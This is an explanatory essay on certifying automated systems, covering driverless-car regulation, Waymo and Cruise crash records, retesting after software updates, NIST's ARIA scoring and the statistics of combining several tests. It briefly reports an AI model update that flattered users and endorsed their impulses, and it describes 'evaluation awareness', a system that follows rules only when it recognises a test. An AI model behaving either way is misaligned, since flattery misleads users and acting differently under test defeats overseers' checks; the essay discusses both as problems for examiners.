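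The British government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of its draft. Trials in Britain are too small to show whether a system meets such a target. Crash risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' records have been unreliable. Collision figures also arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good objections to a target for crashes on the road, but they don't apply to a pass mark for a track test.

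The most detailed criticism comes from the car industry's American lobby group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026). It supported adopting the rules but complained that the draft doesn't define how much validation is "sufficient", so testing could go on indefinitely. It also argued that regulating a company's processes doesn't establish a minimum level of performance. American vehicle standards have to be objective because manufacturers certify their own compliance, and they can't certify that a car drives as well as a careful driver unless someone has specified how to check.

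The Alliance's point about the missing threshold is strong, although the Alliance has an interest in lighter regulation and the same letter objects that the requirements for simulators are too specific. Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions, and under the treaty for Regulation 185, the more lenient authority's approval would count in the other's country. Manufacturers would then have a reason to apply wherever reviewers were easiest to satisfy.

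Regulators could combine methods by requiring every driverless car used in cities to stop for a dummy in plain view at stated speeds and leaving rarer dangers to the safety case. Autoware.Universe hit most of the pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in Michigan's simulator, so even an easy test like this would exclude some systems. China's more detailed standards may end up similar.

### Why road mileage is slow evidence

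*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, says the "true test" of these systems will come from operational experience. That experience takes a long time to accumulate because human drivers rarely cause fatal crashes. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study.

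"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

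Estimating the death rate precisely takes far longer. The proportional uncertainty in a count of *k* deaths is about 1.96/√*k*, so an estimate within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years.

A fleet can be compared with human drivers much sooner on less serious events. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive without any such event to show with 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. The human rates come from different places and are meant only to show the scale.

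| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported crash | 3.0 | 1 million | 17 days |
| Crash with a serious injury | 0.23 | 13 million | 7 months |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 12.5 years |

But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths. A car that never scrapes a bumper in traffic might still have a rare fault that makes it drive into a stationary lorry at full speed.

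Mileage is also direct evidence only about the software version in use at the time. If the company updates the 100 cars every month, each version covers about 1.8 million miles. Even with no serious injuries over that distance, a version's true serious-injury rate could be seven times that of human drivers. Combining mileage across versions makes sense only if each version is at least as safe as the last, which is what the company is trying to prove.

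### Waymo's record

The American robotaxi company Waymo has driven enough miles to support some conclusions about serious injuries. *Automated vehicles* cites Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, while crashes that injured cyclists and those that injured motorcyclists were each 82% less common.

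The 95% interval for the reduction in serious-injury crashes is wide, from 39% to 99%, because the cars had only two such crashes, compared with about 13 expected from human drivers. The distance driven is still too short to draw conclusions about deaths. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet of average human drivers would have about a 54% chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death.

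Waymo's researchers compared the cars with human drivers in the same cities, whereas a national benchmark would have included quiet country roads. They also adjusted for minor injuries that people don't report to the police. Robotaxi companies have to report even small crashes, so without this adjustment human drivers would have looked safer than they are.

Insurance claims provide a partial check, because they don't depend on police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have more safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo supplied its own data for this study too, and analyzed it with the insurer Swiss Re.

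All these comparisons are with ordinary drivers, while the UN standard refers to competent and careful ones. Suppose drunk or distracted people do 10% of the driving and have half the serious crashes. The other drivers' crash rate would then be about 56% of the average, because they have half the crashes in 90% of the miles. Waymo's rate, at 15% of the average, would still be 73% lower than theirs. But at the upper end of the interval, Waymo's rate is 61% of the average, which would be about 10% higher than theirs.

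The British draft principles would require comparing driverless vehicles with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places. Waymo's American figures don't provide that comparison, though they make it quite likely that its cars would do well in one. The figures are evidence only about Waymo's software of early 2025, so later versions and other companies' vehicles need their own records.

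### Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported in April 2023 that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. In August, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had Cruise halve its fleet while the department investigated.

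On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and triggered its usual response of pulling over to clear the road. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles per hour.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not disclosed the second movement at a meeting the day after the crash. A law firm that reviewed the events for Cruise found that employees had tried to play the whole video in meetings, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, and General Motors stopped funding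 the robotaxi business in December 2024.

California had relied largely on the company's own certifications and test records. The approval process had not included tests of whether a car could detect a person underneath it, or what it would do next. A car's behaviour after a collision was an obvious thing to test, because a car that carries passengers will sooner or later hit somebody, even if an examiner could hardly have foreseen this exact chain of events. Examiners could have started by placing a dummy partly under a stationary car.

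Crash statistics were a poor guide to this fault as well. A human driver might also have failed to avoid the first impact, and the crash counts as one collision whether or not the car then drives off. Only an investigation of the individual crash could show what had gone wrong, and that depended on the company disclosing what it knew.

Under the UN draft, a vehicle must remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that help may be slow to arrive in parts of the United States, and that a car stopped in a fast lane is dangerous. An exception for such places could meet the objection, provided the car can first reliably check that nobody is trapped.

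Regulators also need a practical way to stop a fleet. Sandhu and colleagues report that, under the new rules, vehicles must allow automated driving to be switched off remotely and kept off until it is authorised again. AAMVA suggests graduated responses, from a notice to the manufacturer to temporary restrictions. California's order to halve the fleet was a step of this kind, and it put fewer people at risk, although every remaining car had the same fault.

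### When an update makes a new system

The UN rules assume that a vehicle's driving changes only when the manufacturer sends new software, not through learning on the road. Manufacturers must have a process for managing updates. How large an update must be to require a new approval seems unsettled, since a May 2026 work list summarised by GlobalAutoRegs still includes "system updates and thresholds".

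One way to decide what to recheck after an update is to find every claim in the safety case that depends on the changed part. New brake software, for example, requires rechecking the claim about stopping distances but not the one about detecting pedestrians at night. This method is better than measuring how much code changed, because a developer can rewrite the passenger display without affecting safety, or change one number and make the car brake half a second later.

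This saves work only if the parts are separate. In some cars, a single neural network turns camera images into steering and braking. Retraining it to handle roundabouts could change how it treats pedestrians, so every claim about its driving must be checked again. Language models have the same problem. For the prescription system from earlier sections, an examiner might set the following minimum requirements.

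| Change | What it could affect | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | Everything | All tests, then a new period of supervision |
| Edited instructions (the prompt) | Any decision, most often those near the edit | Replay of past requests and all tests of the rules |
| New tool, such as access to hospital records | What the system knows and can do | Tests with the tool working, failing and returning wrong data |
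| New medicine on the permitted list | The operating conditions | Tests for that medicine and its interactions |

Adding just "avoid unnecessary referrals" to a prompt could turn hundreds of referrals into approvals. Changing the harness can also affect results, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Replaying past requests through both versions, an option for Doctronic's updates too, can carry some of the old version's evidence over to the new one. Let *e* be the old version's error rate and *d* the share of requests on which the two versions decide differently. The new version can add errors only where the decisions differ, so its error rate is at most:

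*e* + *d*

If both versions process 10,000 randomly chosen past requests and make the same decision every time, *d* is probably below 0.03%, and so is any increase in errors on requests of that kind. This comparison doesn't require a doctor to grade the decisions. Because a language model may answer the same request differently on different days, the examiner should first run the old version twice to measure how often its decisions change.

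The method works less well when a system's actions change what happens next. If the new version asks a patient a different question, the old transcript won't contain the patient's answer. A recorded drive has the same limitation, since a pedestrian who saw the car brake earlier might have crossed sooner. In such cases the examiner needs a simulated patient or a traffic simulator, and has to check that it is realistic.

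Language-model services are harder to keep certified than cars. A car can keep its approved software for years, but a clinic may rent its model from another company, which can alter or retire it on its own schedule. The certificate should therefore name an exact version, require notice of any change, and lapse when that version is retired unless its replacement has passed certification.

A company's own tests may not catch a bad update. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update had done well in automated tests and a small trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release, and could restore the previous version quickly because it had kept it.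 It would be sensible for any certificate to require developers to do the same.

Retesting also has to keep pace with releases. A user trial like Oxford's is feasible for a version that will be used for a year, but not for one that will be replaced after two months. For short-lived versions, the examiner could require replays and fresh test questions before release, then have staff check more decisions than usual for the first few weeks.

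Some updates can't wait for even that. If the prescription system starts approving a dangerous combination of medicines, delaying the repair until testing is complete leaves patients exposed to a known fault. The developer could immediately block that combination with a simple rule, send the affected requests to a doctor, and put the repaired model through the full retest before lifting the block.

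## Combining the parts into one decision

An examiner who has given a system several kinds of test still has to decide whether to certify it. In the pilot of its ARIA programme, the US standards institute NIST put AI applications through three kinds of test and combined the results into one risk score. ARIA is a research programme, so no application passed or failed, but NIST published the scores, and anyone can combine them differently and see what changes.

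### NIST's ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application did at least one of three jobs: discussing a television series without spoiling the plot, planning meals to suit a user's diet, or planning a trip.

Model testing used a short script, which for the meal planner was eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including requests to allow for nut allergies and coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules, for example by suggesting an ingredient the user couldn't eat. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation, so an application couldn't do well by refusing everything. In field testing, people used the applications for their own plans. Seven annotators then assessed 508 dialogues,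 and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

NIST used a measurement tree to combine these data. *Branching Out* (2025), by Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, describes the method. The raw answers are at the bottom of the tree, and each point above them summarises the points directly below it, using a rule the designer chooses. For example, ratings of 1, 3, 2 and 2 can be grouped into the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2). If every point takes the average, both pairs score 2, and so does the top. If every point takes the maximum, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the top scores 3.

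The pilot's scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. NIST mostly averaged the answers within each kind of test, then used the worst of the three results as the overall score. NIST (2025) published figures for three applications. The last row of this table is a plain average, which NIST did not use.

| | A: trips | B: television | C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
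| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (worst of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each concerns a different application doing a different job. Within a column, the choice of rule matters. If an examiner had set a limit of 5, application C would have failed on its worst score but passed on its average. The average doesn't show C's bad result in model testing, where the annotators' answers gave it risk scores of 9.00 for basic functionality and 7.00 for response quality.

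Averaging at a lower level can hide a bad score, and taking the worst score at the top level doesn't reveal it. In model testing, application A scored 3.00 for rule violations, but NIST averaged this with three scores of zero and one of 0.62 to get the reassuring 0.72 in the table. Taking the worst score at every level would be no better, because all three applications would then score above 7. For A and B, the worst single item was superfluous information in field testing. Most people would rather skip some unwanted travel tips than miss a train because of a false timetable, so an examiner has to decide which faults matter before choosing a formula.

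Even the choice between the median and the mean can change the result. Field testers' answers about application B gave scores of 5.00 on three questions, 1.67 on accuracy and 0 on spoilers. NIST used the median, 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered B's field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming would then have been B's worst test, and B's overall score would have been 3.55.

### When the tests disagree

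Application C did badly with scripted prompts and fairly well with human users. Greenberg and colleagues give three possible reasons: users missed problems that annotators noticed, C handles single automated prompts poorly, or the scripted prompts were unlike real requests.

The published scores count against the first explanation. Annotators answered the same five questions about C's scripted dialogues and its dialogues with field testers. Their answers average 6.30 for the scripted dialogues and 2.84 for the field testers' dialogues, so even the annotators found far fewer problems when people used C normally. NIST could choose between the other two explanations by sending the field testers' opening messages to C by script. If C handled them well, the original prompts would be the more likely cause.

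The answer would matter to an examiner, and no rule for combining scores can provide it. If the prompts were unrealistic, the 6.30 is weak evidence of performance on the job. If C fails when a user asks one question and leaves, some real users will get bad recipes.

All of these figures come from small samples. The analysis in *Branching Out* had 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and its scores have no uncertainty estimates, so Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the models. NIST plans to add these estimates and to experiment with weights.

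NIST has since turned to helping others design such assessments. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment from several "events", based on an organisation's own objectives. On 18 September, NIST followed it with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. An examiner could use either to plan the tests, but would still have to decide what result is good enough for the job.

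### Averages, separate pass marks and safety cases

A compensatory rule averages the parts. Suppose the prescription system from earlier sections scores 98% on its benchmark, 96% on its knowledge test and 70% in a field trial. Its average is 88%, so it would pass if the pass mark were 88%, despite getting three in ten real requests wrong. It would fail under a conjunctive rule that required 88% in every part.

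Averaging makes sense when several scores measure the same ability, because their random errors partly cancel. This is why a clinical exam combines a candidate's results from many stations. Averaging makes much less sense when a job needs several abilities and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. An examiner can average the scores within each part and require a pass in every part. Some single mistakes should fail a system whatever its average, as one collision does in the University of Michigan's driving test.

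NIST's worst-score rule is the same as a conjunctive rule with one limit for every part, since the worst score is below 5 only if all the scores are. Using it therefore assumes that a 5 means the same thing in each test. It is hard to say whether a 5 from people trying to break a meal planner is as bad as a 5 from people using it to cook dinner, and setting a separate limit for each test avoids having to decide.

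The worst score is also more sensitive to chance. Suppose an application's true risk is 3 in every test, and each test gives a reading of 2 or 4 with equal probability. The average of three readings has an expected value of 3. The worst of three will be 4 seven times out of eight, and the worst of ten will almost always be 4. If the worst score were used, a developer would have a reason to agree to as few tests as possible.

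A safety case replaces the formula with an argument. The developer of application C would have to explain the gap between 6.30 and 2.80, and a reviewer could demand the experiment with the field testers' messages. A reviewer may accept a poor explanation, so it would be sensible to require a pass in every part as well as a safety case. The reviewer could then refuse a system that had passed every part, but couldn't approve one that had failed any of them.

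Some engineers attach probabilities to a safety case. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of three claims, all of which must be true. If the claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86%. If the reviewer doesn't know how the claims are related, the 5% doubts can be added together, which leaves confidence of at least 85%. With ten such claims, the two figures fall to about 60% and 50%.

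Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these calculations, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they consider them too pessimistic for general use. The calculations ignore why an argument has several claims. If one claim concerns drug interactions and another concerns forged prescriptions, both have to be true and the doubts accumulate, but if two different tests look for the same fault, the second should increase confidence. They also want reviewers to check the argument's logic before calculating anything. They point out that before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates of risk that were too low.

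### How many incompetent systems get through

Suppose an incompetent prescription system has a 30% chance of passing the benchmark, a 60% chance of passing the knowledge test and a 10% chance of passing the field trial. For a competent system, the chances are 95%, 95% and 90%. If the three results are independent, an incompetent system will pass everything with a probability of:

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.018

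If systems must pass all three parts, 1.8% of incompetent systems get a certificate. A competent system passes all three with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.81, so about 19% of competent systems fail. Other rules would give different rates.

| Requirement | Incompetent systems that pass | Competent systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial only | 10% | 10% |
| Benchmark and field trial | 3% | 14.5% |
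| All three parts | 1.8% | 19% |
| Any two of the three | 23% | 1% |

If one failure is allowed, competent systems are very likely to pass, but so will nearly a quarter of the incompetent ones, mostly because they pass the benchmark and the knowledge test. This would be a bad rule for a system whose mistakes could poison people.

The share of certificates that are mistaken also depends on how many of the applicants are incompetent. Suppose 1,000 systems apply and half are incompetent. A scheme that requires all three parts certifies 9 incompetent systems and about 406 competent ones, so about 2% of its certificates are mistaken. If 900 of the applicants are incompetent, it certifies 16 of them and 81 competent systems, so 17% of its certificates are mistaken. A scheme that attracts many incompetent applicants therefore needs stricter tests to keep its certificates equally trustworthy.

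### Parts that overlap

The 1.8% figure assumes independence, which is unlikely. Suppose every incompetent system that passes the benchmark also passes the knowledge test, perhaps because both cover the same facts about medicines. The knowledge test then rejects none of these systems, and the false-pass rate is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%.

Overlap can arise even when the parts have no questions in common, because some incompetent systems are better than others. Suppose half of the incompetent systems are nearly competent, with chances of 50%, 90% and 18% of passing the three parts, while the other half have chances of 10%, 30% and 2%. The averages are still 30%, 60% and 10%. But the nearly competent half will pass all three parts 8.1% of the time and the other half almost never, so the overall false-pass rate is 4.1%, more than twice the original figure. However strongly the results are related,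 this rate can't exceed 10%, because only 10% of incompetent systems pass the field trial.

Evaluation awareness is another possible cause. A system that follows the rules only when it recognises a test may behave well in all three parts and badly afterwards. Adding a fourth test that the system can recognise would do little to expose this behaviour.

An examiner could measure the overlap by putting deliberately damaged systems through the whole process. Some might know nothing about kidney disease, and others might approve requests from insistent patients. Testing them on real patients would be unethical, but they could draft decisions that nobody acts on. Estimating a rate near 2% would take hundreds of damaged systems, and they would need to come from several models because variants of one model are likely to share its strengths.

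Retakes make the rule for combining results more important. Suppose each system gets two attempts with fresh questions, and the results are independent. If a system that fails must repeat the whole examination, 3.6% of incompetent systems will pass, as will 96.5% of competent ones. If it must repeat only the parts it failed, 8.1% of incompetent systems will pass, as will 98.5% of competent ones. Letting developers keep old passes therefore saves money, especially on field trials, but more than doubles the false passes. It also lets a developer pass different parts with different versions of its system, unless the examiner requires one version throughout.

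### When a second kind of evidence helps

Combining several parts is most useful when they rely on different assumptions. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of a protection system that handles 4,603 test demands without failing. If the tests are representative of real demands, this result gives 99% confidence that the system meets a target of failing less than once in 1,000 demands. But engineers may be only 99% sure that the tests are representative. If they assume that the system misses the target when the tests are unrepresentative, their doubt about the system rises from 1% to about 2%.

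More tests of the same kind can never bring that doubt below 1%. A different kind of evidence might, such as a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. For a similar reason, the safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power plant used two lines of argument about its protection software.

Two independent arguments that each give 90% confidence would together give 99%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that real arguments are often independent. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled how an expert's doubt should change after successful testing and a successful proof. The proof depends on a correct specification, and the testing depends on an oracle, which decides whether each test result was right, so a mistake about what the system should do could spoil both.

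The table gives the remaining doubt in three of their examples. The last column shows what the expert would get by simply multiplying the doubts from the two kinds of evidence.

| Example | After testing only | After proof only | After both | Doubts multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 12% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Second | 7.4% | 12% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| Third | 0.04% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.001% |

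In the first example, the second kind of evidence removes nearly two-thirds of the doubt, which is useful but much less than multiplication would give. In the second example, the expert expects the specification and the oracle to be wrong together, so adding the proof to the testing barely helps.

In the third example, the proof reduces doubt when it is the only evidence, but adding it to the testing increases doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. This happens because, under the model's assumptions, any system will pass a check against a faulty specification, while very few will pass a check against a correct one. A pass therefore suggests that the specification may be faulty, and a system built to a faulty specification is more likely to fail.

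Something similar could happen with the prescription system. Suppose its developer built it around a published list of dangerous drug combinations, and the examiner writes the knowledge test from the same list. After a successful field trial, the examiner believes the following:

- The list is complete with a probability of 99%. If so, the system is competent with a probability of 98%.
- If the list is incomplete, the system is competent with a probability of only 20%.

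Overall confidence in the system is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.20, or 97%. The system now gets a perfect score on the knowledge test. If the list is complete, it is long and contains many difficult cases, so a competent system gets a perfect score only 5% of the time and an incompetent one never does. If the list is incomplete, the difficult cases are missing and every system gets a perfect score.

The probability that the list is complete, the system is competent and the score is perfect is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.0485. The corresponding probabilities with an incomplete list are 0.002 for a competent system and 0.008 for an incompetent one. Confidence in the system is now:

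(0.0485 + 0.002) / (0.0485 + 0.002 + 0.008) ≈ 0.86

The perfect score reduced the examiner's confidence from 97% to 86%. A score of 96% would have been more reassuring, because it would have shown that the test was hard enough to catch mistakes.

Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold beliefs that lead to such reversals, and some of the numbers in their third example look implausible. The smaller problem in their second example seems much more common. An examiner can reduce both problems by checking the answer key separately, for instance by having hospital pharmacists search it for missing combinations, and by confirming that a damaged system fails the test.

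### Order, pass marks and weights

If a candidate must pass every part, the order of the parts affects the cost of testing and the number of people exposed to incompetent systems. It doesn't affect which candidates pass, as long as earlier results don't influence later ones. Suppose there are 100 candidates, half of them competent, with the pass rates used above. If the field trial comes first, all 100 go through it, including the 50 incompetent ones. If the benchmark and knowledge test come first, about 54 reach the field trial, and 9 of those are incompetent.

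The doctors who supervise the field trial shouldn't know the earlier scores. A doctor who has heard that a system got 98% on its benchmark may look less carefully at an odd renewal, and the field trial would then repeat the benchmark's mistakes.

When the benchmark comes first, systems that fail it never reach the field trial, so the examiner can't find out whether it is rejecting good ones. The examiner could check this at no risk to patients by letting a few failed systems, chosen at random, continue to the trial and reviewing their decisions instead of sending them to the pharmacy.

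Examiners should set pass marks before they see any results. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, covers success criteria and the uncertainty of the estimates behind them in its first phase.

The pass marks for the different parts also have to be set together. If a certificate requires a system to pass ten independent parts, and a competent system passes each one 95% of the time, it will fail at least one part about 40% of the time. For 90% of competent systems to pass an examination with three such parts, each part must pass about 96.5% of them. Lowering the pass marks would achieve this but would also admit more incompetent systems. Longer tests are better because they reduce the effect of luck on both groups, though a longer field trial may be expensive.

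An examiner needs weights only when averaging scores, but the weights can decide the result. Application C's average risk in the ARIA pilot is 4.16 with equal weights. It falls to 3.82 if field testing counts for half and rises to 4.70 if model testing does. If the limit were 4, C would pass or fail depending on the weights, and reasonable people could disagree about which to use. When this happens, an examiner should treat the case as undecided and collect more evidence.

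According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, future versions of ARIA will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. That suits a hospital choosing a product for its own use, but a certifier has to use the same weights for every system applying for the same job. Otherwise, each developer would argue for the weights that favour its own system.

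### Examiners, fees and secret questions

An examiner should be independent of the developer. Utah's prescription pilot lacks this independence because the company's own doctors review its system, as does AIUC-1, because one firm writes the standard, runs the tests and sells the insurance. Even an outside examiner has a conflict of interest if developers choose who tests their systems, since an examiner known for rejecting systems will lose customers.

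The regulator can reasonably charge the developer for the examination, because the developer will profit from the certificate. The regulator could collect a fixed fee in advance, assign an examiner by lottery and refund nothing after a failure. The examiner would then earn the same whatever the result. Charging for each attempt would also discourage developers from applying repeatedly in the hope of passing by luck. The fee might keep out small companies, so a state that wants them to apply could pay part of it.

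The parts should also be independent of one another, and hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee that. If one team writes the answer key, chooses the grading model and trains the field supervisors, its misunderstandings will affect all three parts. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention safety arguments in which separate teams analyse the same evidence without communicating. This should catch one team's slips, but not errors that the teams learned from the same textbook.

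Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that, for more than a century, physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though groups around the world were checking one another's work. An examiner may therefore gain more by involving different kinds of people than by adding more people of the same kind. For example, pharmacists could write the knowledge test, doctors could supervise the field trial, and patients could report what happened after they took their medicine.

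Keeping the questions secret also helps keep the parts independent. If a developer obtains the questions for both the benchmark and the knowledge test, even an incompetent system can pass them. The field trial is then the only real obstacle, and the false-pass rate rises from 1.8% to 10%. Having separate organisations hold separate question banks would make it harder for a developer to obtain both sets.

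The rules should be public. Under *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), developers received test packets setting out the limits their applications had to respect. It would be unfair to fail a developer for breaking a rule it never saw, but the developer doesn't need to know which patient will ask for early opioids. After each round, the examiner could publish the used questions so outsiders can check them for faults.

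### What the certificate covers

The parts of an examination rarely cover exactly the same conditions. Suppose the prescription system's tests had the following coverage.

| Part | Medicines | Patients | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 190 | Adults and children | English and Spanish |
| Knowledge test | 190 | Adults and children | English |
| Field trial | 60 | Adults | English and Spanish |

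If the certificate requires a pass in every part, it should cover only the conditions tested in all three parts: 60 medicines, for adults, in English. The developer will probably want all 190 medicines and both languages, and can point to a good result for each in at least one test. But combining the widest coverage from each column would certify the system for Spanish-speaking children on medicines that no patient took in the field trial.

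The strict rule is sometimes too narrow. Two blood-pressure tablets may be so similar that a successful trial with one is good evidence about the other. A safety case is useful because the developer can argue for the extension and pharmacists can look for differences, such as an interaction that only one tablet has. The examiner should record each extension and the reason for it, so that the next examiner can withdraw the extension if the argument proves wrong.

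The certificate should also report the result of each part. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division behind ARIA, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number "is often insufficient" to describe how well an AI system performs. A clinic whose patients often press for early refills will want to know how well the system followed its rules in tests, even if its total score is excellent.

For the system in the table, the certificate might allow a named version, used with the clinic's own record software, to renew 60 listed medicines for English-speaking adults until a given date. It should also require any safeguard used in the field trial, such as having a doctor check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
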